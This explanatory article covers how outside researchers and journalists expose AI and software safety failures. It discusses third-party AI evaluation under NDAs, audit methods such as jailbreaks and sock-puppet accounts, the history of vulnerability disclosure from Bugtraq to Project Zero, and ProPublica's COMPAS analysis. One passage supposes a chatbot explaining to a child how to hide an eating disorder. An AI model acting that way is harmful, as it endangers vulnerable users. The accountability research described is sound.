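# How outside researchers and journalists have changed AI industry practice by exposing safety failures

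## What counts as outside exposure, and how to tell whether it changed anything

An outside exposure occurs when someone who does not work for an artificial intelligence (AI) company makes a failure in one of its systems known, to the company or to the public. That person may be an academic who measures error rates, a security researcher who looks for ways around safeguards, or a journalist who signs up for a product and records what it does. The practice is older than AI. Social scientists have long run audit studies, for instance by sending employers matching job applications under different names to detect discrimination. Computer security also has a tradition of outsiders hunting for bugs, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) likens auditing algorithms to bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws under set rules.

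An exposure can embarrass a company without changing its practice. A change in practice is a lasting change in what companies do, beyond a promise or a fix for the one example in the news. Judging whether such a change happened, and whether the exposure caused it, requires looking carefully at who found the failure, how they found it and what else was happening at the time.

### Who is outside

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, sorts evaluators by their independence from the company. First-party evaluators work for the company, second-party evaluators have a contract with it, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it, though there are grey areas throughout. Evaluators with more access to the system tend to have less freedom to publish.

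| Who | Usual access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Whatever the job requires, including unreleased models | The employer decides |
| Paid contractors | What the contract provides, for a task the company sets | Little without the company's consent |
| Invited evaluators | Often unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | After company review, usually under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
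| Outside researchers | The public product, on a customer's terms | Full, with some risk of account bans or legal threats |
| Journalists | The public product, plus sources and documents | Full, within the limits of the law |

Invited evaluators are the hardest to classify as outsiders or insiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms they work under. The company, which makes ChatGPT, has given outside groups early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the models' raw written reasoning. In return, the groups sign nondisclosure agreements. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published treat the evaluator's work product and the contract's terms as OpenAI's confidential information, and they require written approval before publication. OpenAI offers all of these groups payment, which never depends on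 the results, and some decline it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI answered that evaluators may publish freely about tests they run independently on a released model. Findings from before release need OpenAI's approval, and the company has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the safety documents it issues with new models.

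One documented case suggests that a company's right to approve a write-up has a modest effect in practice, though on a sensitive point. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how much harm a malicious user could do by retraining gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. METR worked under an NDA, and OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI's review of the write-up changed none of METR's conclusions, but at OpenAI's request METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published one. The removed passage related to the criteria for calling a model highly dangerous, which were the subject of the only urgent recommendation that METR counted as not fully met.

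Investigators can also face a softer pressure to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the investigators disclosed that this worry influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, since most such arrangements stay private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes access contracts as custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

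Taking part in a test is a poor measure of independence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. The evaluators must also be able to repeat the tests and continue the work over time. The paper's opening example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which built tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise in 2025 and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models.

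### How outsiders find failures

The most common method is to use the product as any customer could. A tester sends many inputs, records the outputs and infers from them how the system behaves, which is roughly what *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) means by an algorithm audit. In a review of 62 such audits, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) counted 30 that relied on direct scraping, the automated collection of whatever a site returns. Scraping is good for describing what a system does but poor for explaining why, because the researcher does not vary the conditions. With chatbots, testers often use a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Because anyone can repeat a published jailbreak, the evidence is hard to dispute, but the company can also easily block that one prompt. Longpre and Appel point out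 that terms of service can deter researchers from looking if a ban on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection is read broadly.

Other testers create sock puppets, accounts that pose as particular users. Two accounts that differ only in stated age or viewing history allow a fair comparison, and *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) likens this design to correspondence studies, which are experiments with matched job applications. A reporter who registers as a 13-year-old and writes down what a chatbot says is running a small, informal version of a sock puppet test. According to *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), sock puppets give researchers the greatest control over a test at low recruitment cost, but their simple histories do not resemble those of real people. A company can therefore always answer that no actual user behaves this way. Testers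 can address this by recruiting real users and collecting what the system shows them, but they give up some control.

An audit against a benchmark is a more formal method. The audit systematically tests a system against a stated standard, with results that others can check, and the benchmark supplies a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Researchers can run the same test on several companies' products and repeat it a year later, which makes this method especially useful for questions of cause. It does not always require access to the system's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their number of queries, computing capacity and access to the internals of the model under test. More queries and capacity helped more than internal access when the auditors estimated the gap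 between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access was decisive when they had to detect that a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small artificial models, so the results may not fully carry over to commercial systems. They do fit the expectation that outsiders can measure unequal treatment through a product's public interface but are badly placed to catch a company that tampers with the test.

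Internal documents from an employee, a court case or a public-records request can show how a system works and what managers knew about it. Outside testing gives limited understanding of the underlying mechanisms, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), and even less of what managers knew. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave *The Wall Street Journal* internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Testing could not have shown that the company had done this research. Facebook replied that the reporting mischaracterized it. Companies often dispute leaks this way, because a document can be a draft, out of date, or one view among several inside the firm. A memo also cannot establish how often a failure reaches users, so the strongest investigations obtain the document and then test the product.

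### Flaws, incidents and vulnerabilities

People who report AI failures use several words for them, sometimes interchangeably. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines them separately. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone or something to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. It is the broadest term and applies whether or not harm was intended or has occurred. An incident is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A vulnerability is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. "Hazard" has the same definition, but security professionals tend to say "vulnerability" and safety engineers "hazard".

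If a researcher using a test account finds that a chatbot will explain to a child how to hide an eating disorder, that is a flaw. An incident occurs when a real child comes to harm. Much outside research concerns flaws, which leaves room for the reply that nobody has been hurt. The definition covers implicit policies as well as written ones, so a company cannot dismiss a finding because its rules never mentioned the behavior, although companies do argue about what their implicit policies are.

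### Four levels of response

The lowest level is denial. The company says that the finding is wrong, that the test was unfair or that somebody else is responsible. It may be right, and a denial backed by evidence can correct a bad study. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses to AI incidents in three public databases. It gives denial its own category because denial protects a reputation without addressing the hazard and can delay people who might address it.

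The next level is a fix for the reported example, such as blocking the prompt or deleting the video. A product or policy change goes further and alters how the system treats all similar cases, through retraining, a new age limit or the removal of a feature. At the highest level, other companies adopt the change as a norm, including companies that no one had criticized.

Real responses often mix the levels. Popchanovska and colleagues give the example of YouTube, whose app for children was showing disturbing videos. YouTube apologized, removed more than 50 channels, tightened enforcement of its guidelines, put age limits on some content and said that thousands of people would be flagging videos around the clock. The channel removals are a fix for reported examples, the age limits are a product change, and the round-the-clock flagging is a promise. A press report that lists these together makes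 the response look larger than it may be. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that a reported response does not prove the company carried it out.

After an AI incident, the party responsible is far more likely to make a public statement than to change the system. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from a public repository. In 51% of them, the party responsible made a public statement, which could be a denial or an apology. About 11% led to a change in the design of the system, and 4% to the end of a product or feature. A language model did most of the sorting and agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions, so the smaller figures are approximate, but the gap between statements and redesigns is much too wide to be explained by coding errors. Neither this classification nor the one by Popchanovska and colleagues has a category for norms that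 spread from one company to the next, so anyone studying that spread, the fourth level, has to trace it case by case.

### Whether the exposure caused the change

Timing alone is weak evidence that a finding led to a change, but it can rule that out, since a change that began before the company heard of the finding cannot be a result of it. The relevant date is when the company was first privately notified. This may be months before publication if the researcher followed coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Someone who looks only at the publication date may wrongly conclude that the company had already been acting on its own.

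A company's stated reason for a change is more useful when it is specific. OpenAI recorded which recommendations on gpt-oss it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others, and METR then checked the urgent recommendations against the published paper. This is about as well documented as attribution gets. Usually, the company only mentions "feedback" in a blog post. It may also understate a critic's influence because giving credit could look like an admission in court, or overstate a respected researcher's influence to seem responsive.

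Comparing the companies an exposure named with companies it did not name gives stronger evidence of its effect. If both groups' products improved equally over the same months, general technical progress is the likelier explanation. The follow-up to an audit of facial analysis software made this comparison. The method is biased toward understating the exposure's effect, though, because unnamed companies may also learn of the flaw and quietly fix it.

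A change that follows exposure may also have other causes, chiefly lawsuits, regulators and updates that the company had already planned. Xiao and colleagues found legal action in 176 of their 1,060 incidents and investigations by regulators or other public bodies in 220, and they conclude that investigative journalism rarely leads to accountability on its own. One of their examples is an analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey built for the Rikers Island jail in New York, which stayed in use after the news organization ProPublica exposed its problems. But legal and government action are not always separate causes, because exposure can prompt them. In South Korea, the journalist Ko Narin exposed the spread of deepfake pornography in schools, which led to public anger, then a government investigation, and then a law against possessing or viewing such material.

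Finally, someone has to test the system again. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Xiao and colleagues observe that withdrawn features can also return in modified form. A useful retest needs new examples, because repeating the original ones may show only that the company patched those.

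### The exposures nobody remembers

All of this evidence has a selection bias, so a collection of famous cases will overstate how often exposure works. People remember an exposure mostly because something happened afterwards, such as a product disappearing, a chief executive apologizing or a legislature holding a hearing. Researchers who write to a company and get no answer seldom become case studies. Longpre, quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), says that neither of the usual routes, emailing the developer privately or shaming it on social media, ensures a fix. The article describes the emailed reports as never seen again.

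The incident databases only partly correct for this. They include many failures with no reported response from anyone, about 2,800 of the 9,705 entries that Popchanovska and colleagues processed. But each entry rests on a single article, often the first report of the incident, so a change that the company made six months later would not appear. Databases built from news also favor prominent cases. Records of what companies said or did are sparse even where editors try to keep them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, had tagged responses for just 48 incidents, 25 of which had a single tagged report.

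The effects of outside exposure can also be undercounted. Companies retrain models and repair safeguards without announcing it, and some of those repairs surely began with an outsider's email. Nobody outside the companies can count them, so no one can state a success rate for outside exposure with any confidence. The well-documented cases are better evidence of how exposure leads to changes than of how often it does.

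## How security researchers changed the software industry

Software security has the longest record of outsiders exposing failures and companies changing in response. Most customs for reporting AI flaws come from it, including advance notice to the maker, publication deadlines and bug bounties. Economists have also tried to measure how disclosing software flaws affects companies' behavior.

### From private reports to public mailing lists

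In the early years of computer networks, someone who found a security hole told the company that made the program and waited. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and infected several thousand of them. The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), now known as the CERT Coordination Center, opened at Carnegie Mellon University the same year. CERT collected reports of vulnerabilities, verified each one, alerted the company that made the software and published the details once a fix was available.

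The cryptographer Schneier (2001) argued that this arrangement gave vendors no reason to hurry, because CERT would not publish a hole until there was a fix, and that many holes stayed open for years as a result. He also recalled vendors threatening researchers who wanted to publish and running smear campaigns against some who did. Schneier was a partisan in this debate and named few cases, but by 2001 CERT had given vendors a limit of 45 days, which suggests that they had been slow.

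On November 5, 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an open mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, the list attracted people because nobody edited the reports into vague advisories first. Bugtraq became the center of the movement for full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw at once, with or without a fix. But posters often told the vendor first, and the list encouraged them to do so, according to *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, a 1999 article by Rauch, a founder of the company that ran the list.

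The best early evidence that publication changed vendors' behavior is a comparison by a member of the L0pht, a Boston hacker group, who went by the name Weld Pond. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, published by ZDNet in 2000, he wrote that Microsoft and Lotus, knowing the L0pht would publish, had lately been fixing the flaws he reported within two weeks. Researchers who never meant to go public, he wrote, got a very different response from vendors. This is one man's recollection, and he had a side in the argument.

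### The shaming of Microsoft

Microsoft was the main target. In March 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft was then selling NT as a more secure alternative to the Unix operating system. The company denied that the tool exploited a flaw and said it only showed the importance of protecting administrator accounts.

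That summer Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's loudest critics, and its marketing director for NT told a trade newspaper that hackers "do a service". One of the three, Peiter Zatko of the L0pht, got the impression that the employees had been made to attend. A couple of weeks later the L0pht released a new version of its password cracker along with a string of insults. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, later released Back Orifice, which let an attacker easily take over a Windows machine. Goerzen and Coleman, who interviewed people from this scene, conclude that such campaigns damaged Microsoft's reputation until the company gave in.

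By 2000 security researchers had got Microsoft to answer reports and patch quickly, but programmers were still writing code with buffer overruns. In a buffer overrun, a program accepts more data than it has room for, and an attacker uses the excess to take control. Rauch had claimed that open discussion was teaching programmers to avoid this mistake, and wrote that new exploits of it had fallen from ten a week to a trickle. Less than a year later, ZDNet contributor Weld Pond listed it among the mistakes that programmers kept repeating, and he conceded that full disclosure could not force anyone to test software better. In 2001 the Code Red worm used a buffer overrun in IIS, Microsoft's web server, to infect more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

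### The dispute of 2001

Microsoft already disliked full disclosure, and after the Code Red and Nimda worms it began to campaign against the practice. Scott Culp, who managed the company's security response center, made its case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He blamed the worms partly on researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities. He wrote that every recent worm had attacked a vulnerability for which such instructions were circulating and had used the same techniques, and that some had even used the same file names and identical code.

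He then argued that the instructions helped no one else. An administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works. Publicity had not led users to protect themselves either, because patches had been available before the worms appeared, sometimes for as long as a year, and few people had installed them.

If vendors had patches ready a year ahead, they were responding to reports, and the failure was in getting the patches installed. But Culp's essay leaves open whether vendors would have written those patches so soon without the prospect of publication.

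On November 8, 2001, Microsoft and five security companies announced a coalition against full disclosure. Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* that members would omit exploit instructions and demonstration code from their first advisory on a security hole, then wait 30 days before releasing more details. During that time, they could share the details with law enforcement, one another and clients who had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Elias Levy, who had moderated Bugtraq, called this "an information cartel". Marc Maiffret, whose firm eEye had found some of the most serious holes in IIS, thought Microsoft wanted to spare itself embarrassment. Chris Wysopal, the plan's chief architect, who until recently had called himself Weld Pond, said he wanted the rules to be as strict for vendors as for researchers.

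Schneier replied to Culp within days of the announcement. He asked readers to picture a graph of danger over time. The line rises as more people learn of a vulnerability, jumps when someone writes a tool that exploits it, and falls, though never to zero, when a patch comes out. He called the area under the line the window of exposure. Secrecy keeps the line low for a while but may stretch it out for years, because attackers can find the vulnerability on their own and the vendor feels no pressure. Publication pushes the line up and brings the patch sooner. He also defended demonstration code, writing that without it a vendor can dismiss a report as theoretical and nobody can check whether the patch works.

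Culp and Schneier agreed on more than their language suggests. Culp wanted researchers to go on discussing vulnerabilities, and Schneier wanted them to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy attack tools. They disagreed about who should control the timing and whether the technical details should ever be published. Culp's fear was reasonable. David Litchfield showed demonstration code for a hole in Microsoft's database software at a conference in 2002, and later realized that whoever wrote the Slammer worm might have used it as a template. *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by the security company Duo, records that he came to doubt the value of publishing such code.

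### Worms, researchers and the Gates memo

On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, emailed every full-time employee to announce that security was now the company's highest priority. He wrote that Microsoft had previously made its products attractive by adding features, but that now, when a feature conflicted with security, "we need to choose security". As a first step, 7,000 programmers would stop development for February to take security training, according to a USENIX conference slide, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites *The New York Times*.

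Gates's own explanation for the change points more to worms than to researchers. His memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full, cites the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and a number of "highly publicized computer viruses", but does not credit any researcher. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, gives a similar account in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). The worms led some customers to reconsider using IIS, and analysts at Gartner were advising companies to drop it. Microsoft's compiler team began to think about building in defenses. In October 2001 the team behind .NET, the company's new software platform, showed Howard some bugs it had found itself, which were bad enough that the team stopped work to look for more. In December Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates and gave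 him a copy of a book on writing secure code. The memo followed a few weeks later.

The dates support the same conclusion. Bugtraq had been running for eight years and the campaign against Microsoft for about five, without a comparable redesign. The memo came four months after Nimda. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) describes the memo as the start of Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, so the company had already begun to act during 2001.

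But the two explanations overlap. The worms exploited holes that people had already reported and published, and if Culp was right, the people who wrote them copied from researchers. In the memo, Gates also complained about weekly reports of newly discovered problems and wanted new designs that would produce far fewer of them. He cited a change to the Outlook email program as an example of choosing security, but The Register remarked that Microsoft had made it only after "years of grinding public humiliation". Most likely, researchers taught Microsoft to patch, and the worms, by frightening customers, got it to change how it built software. Researchers then helped shape that change. Microsoft hired Window Snyder, who came from the Boston hacker scene, and she brought outsiders into the company through a conference called BlueHat.

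Skeptics had good reason to wait for results. In *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), a guide to judging Microsoft's progress, Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack wrote that trust has to be earned. About a month after the memo, someone found a security flaw in one of the new .NET programming tools. But the change lasted. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule, known as Patch Tuesday. In 2008 it published its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks for each stage of building a program, which other companies could copy. Microsoft says that over 20 years it assessed more than 70,000 possible vulnerabilities reported by outside researchers and industry partners. That figure measures effort, but the security of the products is harder to judge. James Forshaw, who has studied Windows security since the initiative began, thinks exploitable bugs are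 definitely harder to find than they were, but that there are now more places to look.

### Measuring the effect of disclosure

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tried to measure how much faster vendors patched vulnerabilities because of publication, which anecdotes from the 1990s cannot show. They studied 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003, using records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Because one vulnerability can affect several vendors' products and each vendor must write its own patch, they counted each combination of vulnerability and vendor separately, for a total of 1,429.

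Across the pairs, some vulnerabilities became public at once, others after the vendor had known for a while, and others only when the patch came out. The study used these differences to estimate how disclosure affected the chance that a vendor that had not yet patched would do so on a given day. Disclosure made it nearly two and a half times as likely. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by about 35 days compared with keeping the vulnerability secret. An earlier version of the work, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated a similar increase in likelihood and a somewhat smaller gain of 29 days.

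Vendors also responded faster when CERT handled the case. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT had better lines of communication with vendors, and that vendors valued its analysis of the problem. Pressure may therefore not explain all of the improvement, since a competent intermediary that vendors trusted seems to have helped too. In the 2006 version, the researchers also found that vendors patched severe vulnerabilities sooner than minor ones, and that open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and change, patched faster than companies with closed code.

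The finding supports Schneier's view of how vendors behave, but it does not refute Culp. Even if a patch arrives 35 days sooner, users are exposed until then, and under full disclosure any attacker can learn about the hole in the meantime. The study measured how fast vendors released patches, not how many attacks publication set off, so it cannot show whether users were safer overall.

Plotting the raw data also gives the opposite result. Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, plotted the share of vulnerabilities still unpatched over time in The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). In these survival curves, public vulnerabilities stayed unpatched longer than those that only the vendor knew about. Jones attributed the difference to severity, because people who find a dangerous hole tend to report it privately,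 and vendors fix dangerous holes first. The private group therefore contains more of the urgent cases, and its patches would look faster even if secrecy slowed vendors down.

Jones then fitted a Cox model, a standard method for analyzing waiting times, that accounted for severity. He concluded that patches took 35% longer on average when the report was private, and a later version of the model raised this estimate to 63%. The difference was about 90% for the least severe vulnerabilities and 13% for the most severe, which makes sense if vendors hurry to fix dangerous vulnerabilities whether or not the report is public.

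These percentages deserve little weight. Jones called part of his own calculation "hand waving" and said that the model fitted the data very poorly. His account of the effect's direction is also inconsistent. He wrote that his variable equals one for a private report, and its average effect in the model is positive. In a Cox model of time to a patch, that means patches come sooner for private reports, but he read it as a longer wait, so he got either the coding or the conclusion backwards. His coefficients also imply that at average severity the effect shrank in 2002 and changed sign in 2003, a change hidden by his averaging over the years. His point about severity still holds, and it explains why a simple comparison of public and private reports is misleading.

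### What investors made of it

A vendor might patch faster after disclosure because publicity costs it money. Telang and Wattal (2005) looked for this cost in share prices in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*. They collected 146 vulnerability announcements about the products of 18 listed companies between January 1999 and May 2004. For each announcement, they used 160 earlier days of prices to estimate how the vendor's share price would normally have moved with the market, then compared that estimate with the actual change on the day of the news.

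When a flaw was announced, the vendor's shares fell by an average of 0.63% more than expected, or $0.86 billion in market value. The loss was larger for severe flaws and for those that let an intruder steal information. It was also 0.8 percentage points larger when the vendor had no patch ready. Vendors had a patch in only 24% of cases, so a rough calculation puts the average loss at close to zero when a patch came with the news. This would give a company a strong reason to want advance notice, and Telang and Wattal saw this as an explanation for the vendors' campaign for limited disclosure.

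The evidence is weaker than the dollar figure suggests. Microsoft alone accounted for more than 40% of the announcements. Over windows of three, six and eleven days, the fall in share price was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Telang and Wattal infer from this that the market absorbed the news quickly, but prices may instead have recovered, and the data are too noisy to tell which happened. Investors did not punish a company more when an outsider had found the flaw than when the company had found it, which suggests they were reacting more to the unpatched flaw than to the embarrassment of someone else finding it.

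### Advance notice, payment and the law

The industry settled on coordinated disclosure, a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure in which researchers notify the maker privately and publish later. Researchers wrote the early rules. In 2000 a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy posted a policy that gave vendors five working days to reply. After that, vendors had no deadline for a fix but were expected to stay in touch. The policy was a response to vendors who complained that nobody had given them a chance. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky worked with vendors to repair a flaw he had found in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan the repair, and many vendors released patches on the same day, July 8. Details of the flaw leaked onto a blog within two weeks.

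Microsoft had for years called its preferred practice "responsible" disclosure, implying that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. In 2010 it adopted the term "coordinated disclosure" and accepted that researchers might publish a limited warning if a vendor did not respond. In 2014 an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, set out how vendors should receive reports and announce fixes. By then, the practice companies had once resisted was a norm even for firms that had not been publicly shamed.

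In 2009, three researchers announced at a conference that there would be "No More Free Bugs". They objected to doing weeks of unpaid work for software companies while also taking on legal risk. By then, they could sell their findings to other buyers. One of them, Charlie Miller, had sold a vulnerability in a common Linux program for $50,000, and brokers were soon selling iPhone vulnerabilities to government agencies for $100,000 to $250,000, according to Duo. Companies that had relied on free reports started to pay for them through bug bounties. Microsoft says it began paying in 2011 and had paid more than $40 million by 2022.

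Some companies still opposed outside researchers, and some went to court. In 2005 Michael Lynn prepared a talk for the Black Hat security conference on how to run attack code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had his slides cut out of the printed conference materials and seized CDs that contained his research. Lynn quit his job at Internet Security Systems, a member of Microsoft's 2001 coalition, and gave the talk anyway. Cisco then took legal action against him and the conference, claiming that he had disclosed trade secrets. In 2008 the Boston transit authority obtained a restraining order to stop three MIT students from explaining how to add money to its tickets. The students' slides leaked after the authority attached them to its complaint.

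Threats like these also kept research from being published. Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption in 2001 but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and as Schneier pointed out, buyers had no way to judge who was right. Ferguson's fear was realistic, since Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose software decrypted Adobe's e-books, was arrested that summer.

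In May 2022, the US Department of Justice changed its policy and told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy covers access to a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, where the researcher uses the results mainly to make such products or their users safer. It does not protect someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner. The policy governs only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, as Cisco did, and it does not change companies' terms of service, which is one reason AI researchers have asked for safe harbors of their own.

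### Project Zero and the vulnerabilities that AI finds

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks full time for unknown vulnerabilities in anyone's software. It gave vendors 90 days to fix each flaw, then published the details. Its members are outsiders to Microsoft or Apple, but they work for a competitor, and there was friction from the start. In early 2015 the team released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to patch it.

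Project Zero (2019) justified its 90-day deadline by arguing that nobody can know whether an attacker has already found the same bug, and that a fixed date gives vendors a clear incentive to improve. Security Magazine reported that by 2020 vendors were fixing 97.7% of the bugs the team reported within the deadline. The figure comes from Project Zero itself and has no control group, so better tools and larger security teams may explain some of the improvement. Even so, vendors were fixing bugs much faster than in the 1990s, when holes could stay open for years.

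The rule has changed several times since.

| From | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| 2014 | After the fix, or after 90 days without one |
| January 2020 | On day 90 by default, even if the fix came earlier |
| 2021 | 30 days after the fix, if the vendor fixes the flaw within 90 days |
| July 2025 | As before, with a public notice within about a week that a report exists |
| November 2026 | On day 90, fixed or not, with no extra 30 days |
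| February 2, 2027 | On day 60 |
| January 3, 2028 | On day 30 |

Willis (2025) introduced a notice that gives the vendor, the product and the date of the report, but no details of the flaw. The notice also applied to Big Sleep, an AI system that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind to find vulnerabilities.

Sixteen months later, on November 13, Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI had undermined the disclosure timetable. Language models help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities faster, and two parties are now more likely to find the same bug, so a vulnerability reported today is more dangerous than one reported a year ago. Attackers can also use a patch to work out the vulnerability it fixes. The 30 extra days had given users time to install a patch before the details were published, but Silvanovich now considers it reasonable to assume that exploitation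 begins as soon as the patch appears. If so, withholding the details protects almost nobody and may give users a false sense of safety.

Her last reason is that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so the team can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each bug is really fixed or qualifies for more time. A date that depends only on the day of the report removes those arguments.

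Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps a seven-day limit for holes that attackers are already using. It also allows exceptions where delay would prevent very widespread harm, and the team has granted five in 12 years. In 2028, the team plans to start giving vendors 30 days from the first private report. Microsoft's 2001 proposal also set a 30-day period, but its coalition wanted researchers to hold back the details for that long after the first public advisory.

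It is uncertain whether vendors can keep up. Data from 2000 to 2003 suggest that they fix flaws faster when the public is watching, but vendors then received far fewer reports. A company with many times as many reports and a third of the time to act on them may not have enough engineers, however much publicity it faces. The shorter deadlines also apply to the people who maintain open-source software, according to Shepherd (2026) in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and they may find the deadlines even harder to meet. If they miss one, Project Zero will publish anyway, giving attackers the details of an unpatched flaw.

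## ProPublica and the COMPAS risk score: exposure that the vendor rejected

In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score widely used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, rejected the finding. A working exploit can prove a software vendor wrong when it denies a security hole, but no comparable test could settle this dispute, because Northpointe and ProPublica analyzed the same data and disagreed mainly about what makes a score fair.

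COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a risk score based on 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None is about race, though one is about whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. The software turns the answers into a number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2008 the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, chose COMPAS to help decide which defendants could go home before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department put the scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

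### How ProPublica tested the score

In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might be adding to unjust disparities and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, according to *Machine Bias* (2016), so ProPublica's reporters did their own study. Julia Angwin, who led the team, later wrote in The Markup that the work took two years. Researchers at Florida State University had already examined COMPAS in Broward in 2010 and found it about equally accurate for defendants of different races, but they had not checked whether its mistakes differed by race.

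Florida has strong open-records laws, and ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 from the sheriff. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the team kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. To compare errors, the team used 7,214 people whom it believed it could follow for at least two years.

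ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years for a crime committed after the one that had led to the score. It did not count traffic tickets, some municipal violations or arrests for missing a court date. It took the two-year period from Northpointe's own user guide. It classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to the guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do.

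| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of those not arrested again whom COMPAS had rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share of those arrested again whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings that proved right | 63% | 59% |

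Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Critics objected that the cutoff was too low, but when ProPublica counted only high scores, the ratio grew to about three to one. In a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later arrests, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score.

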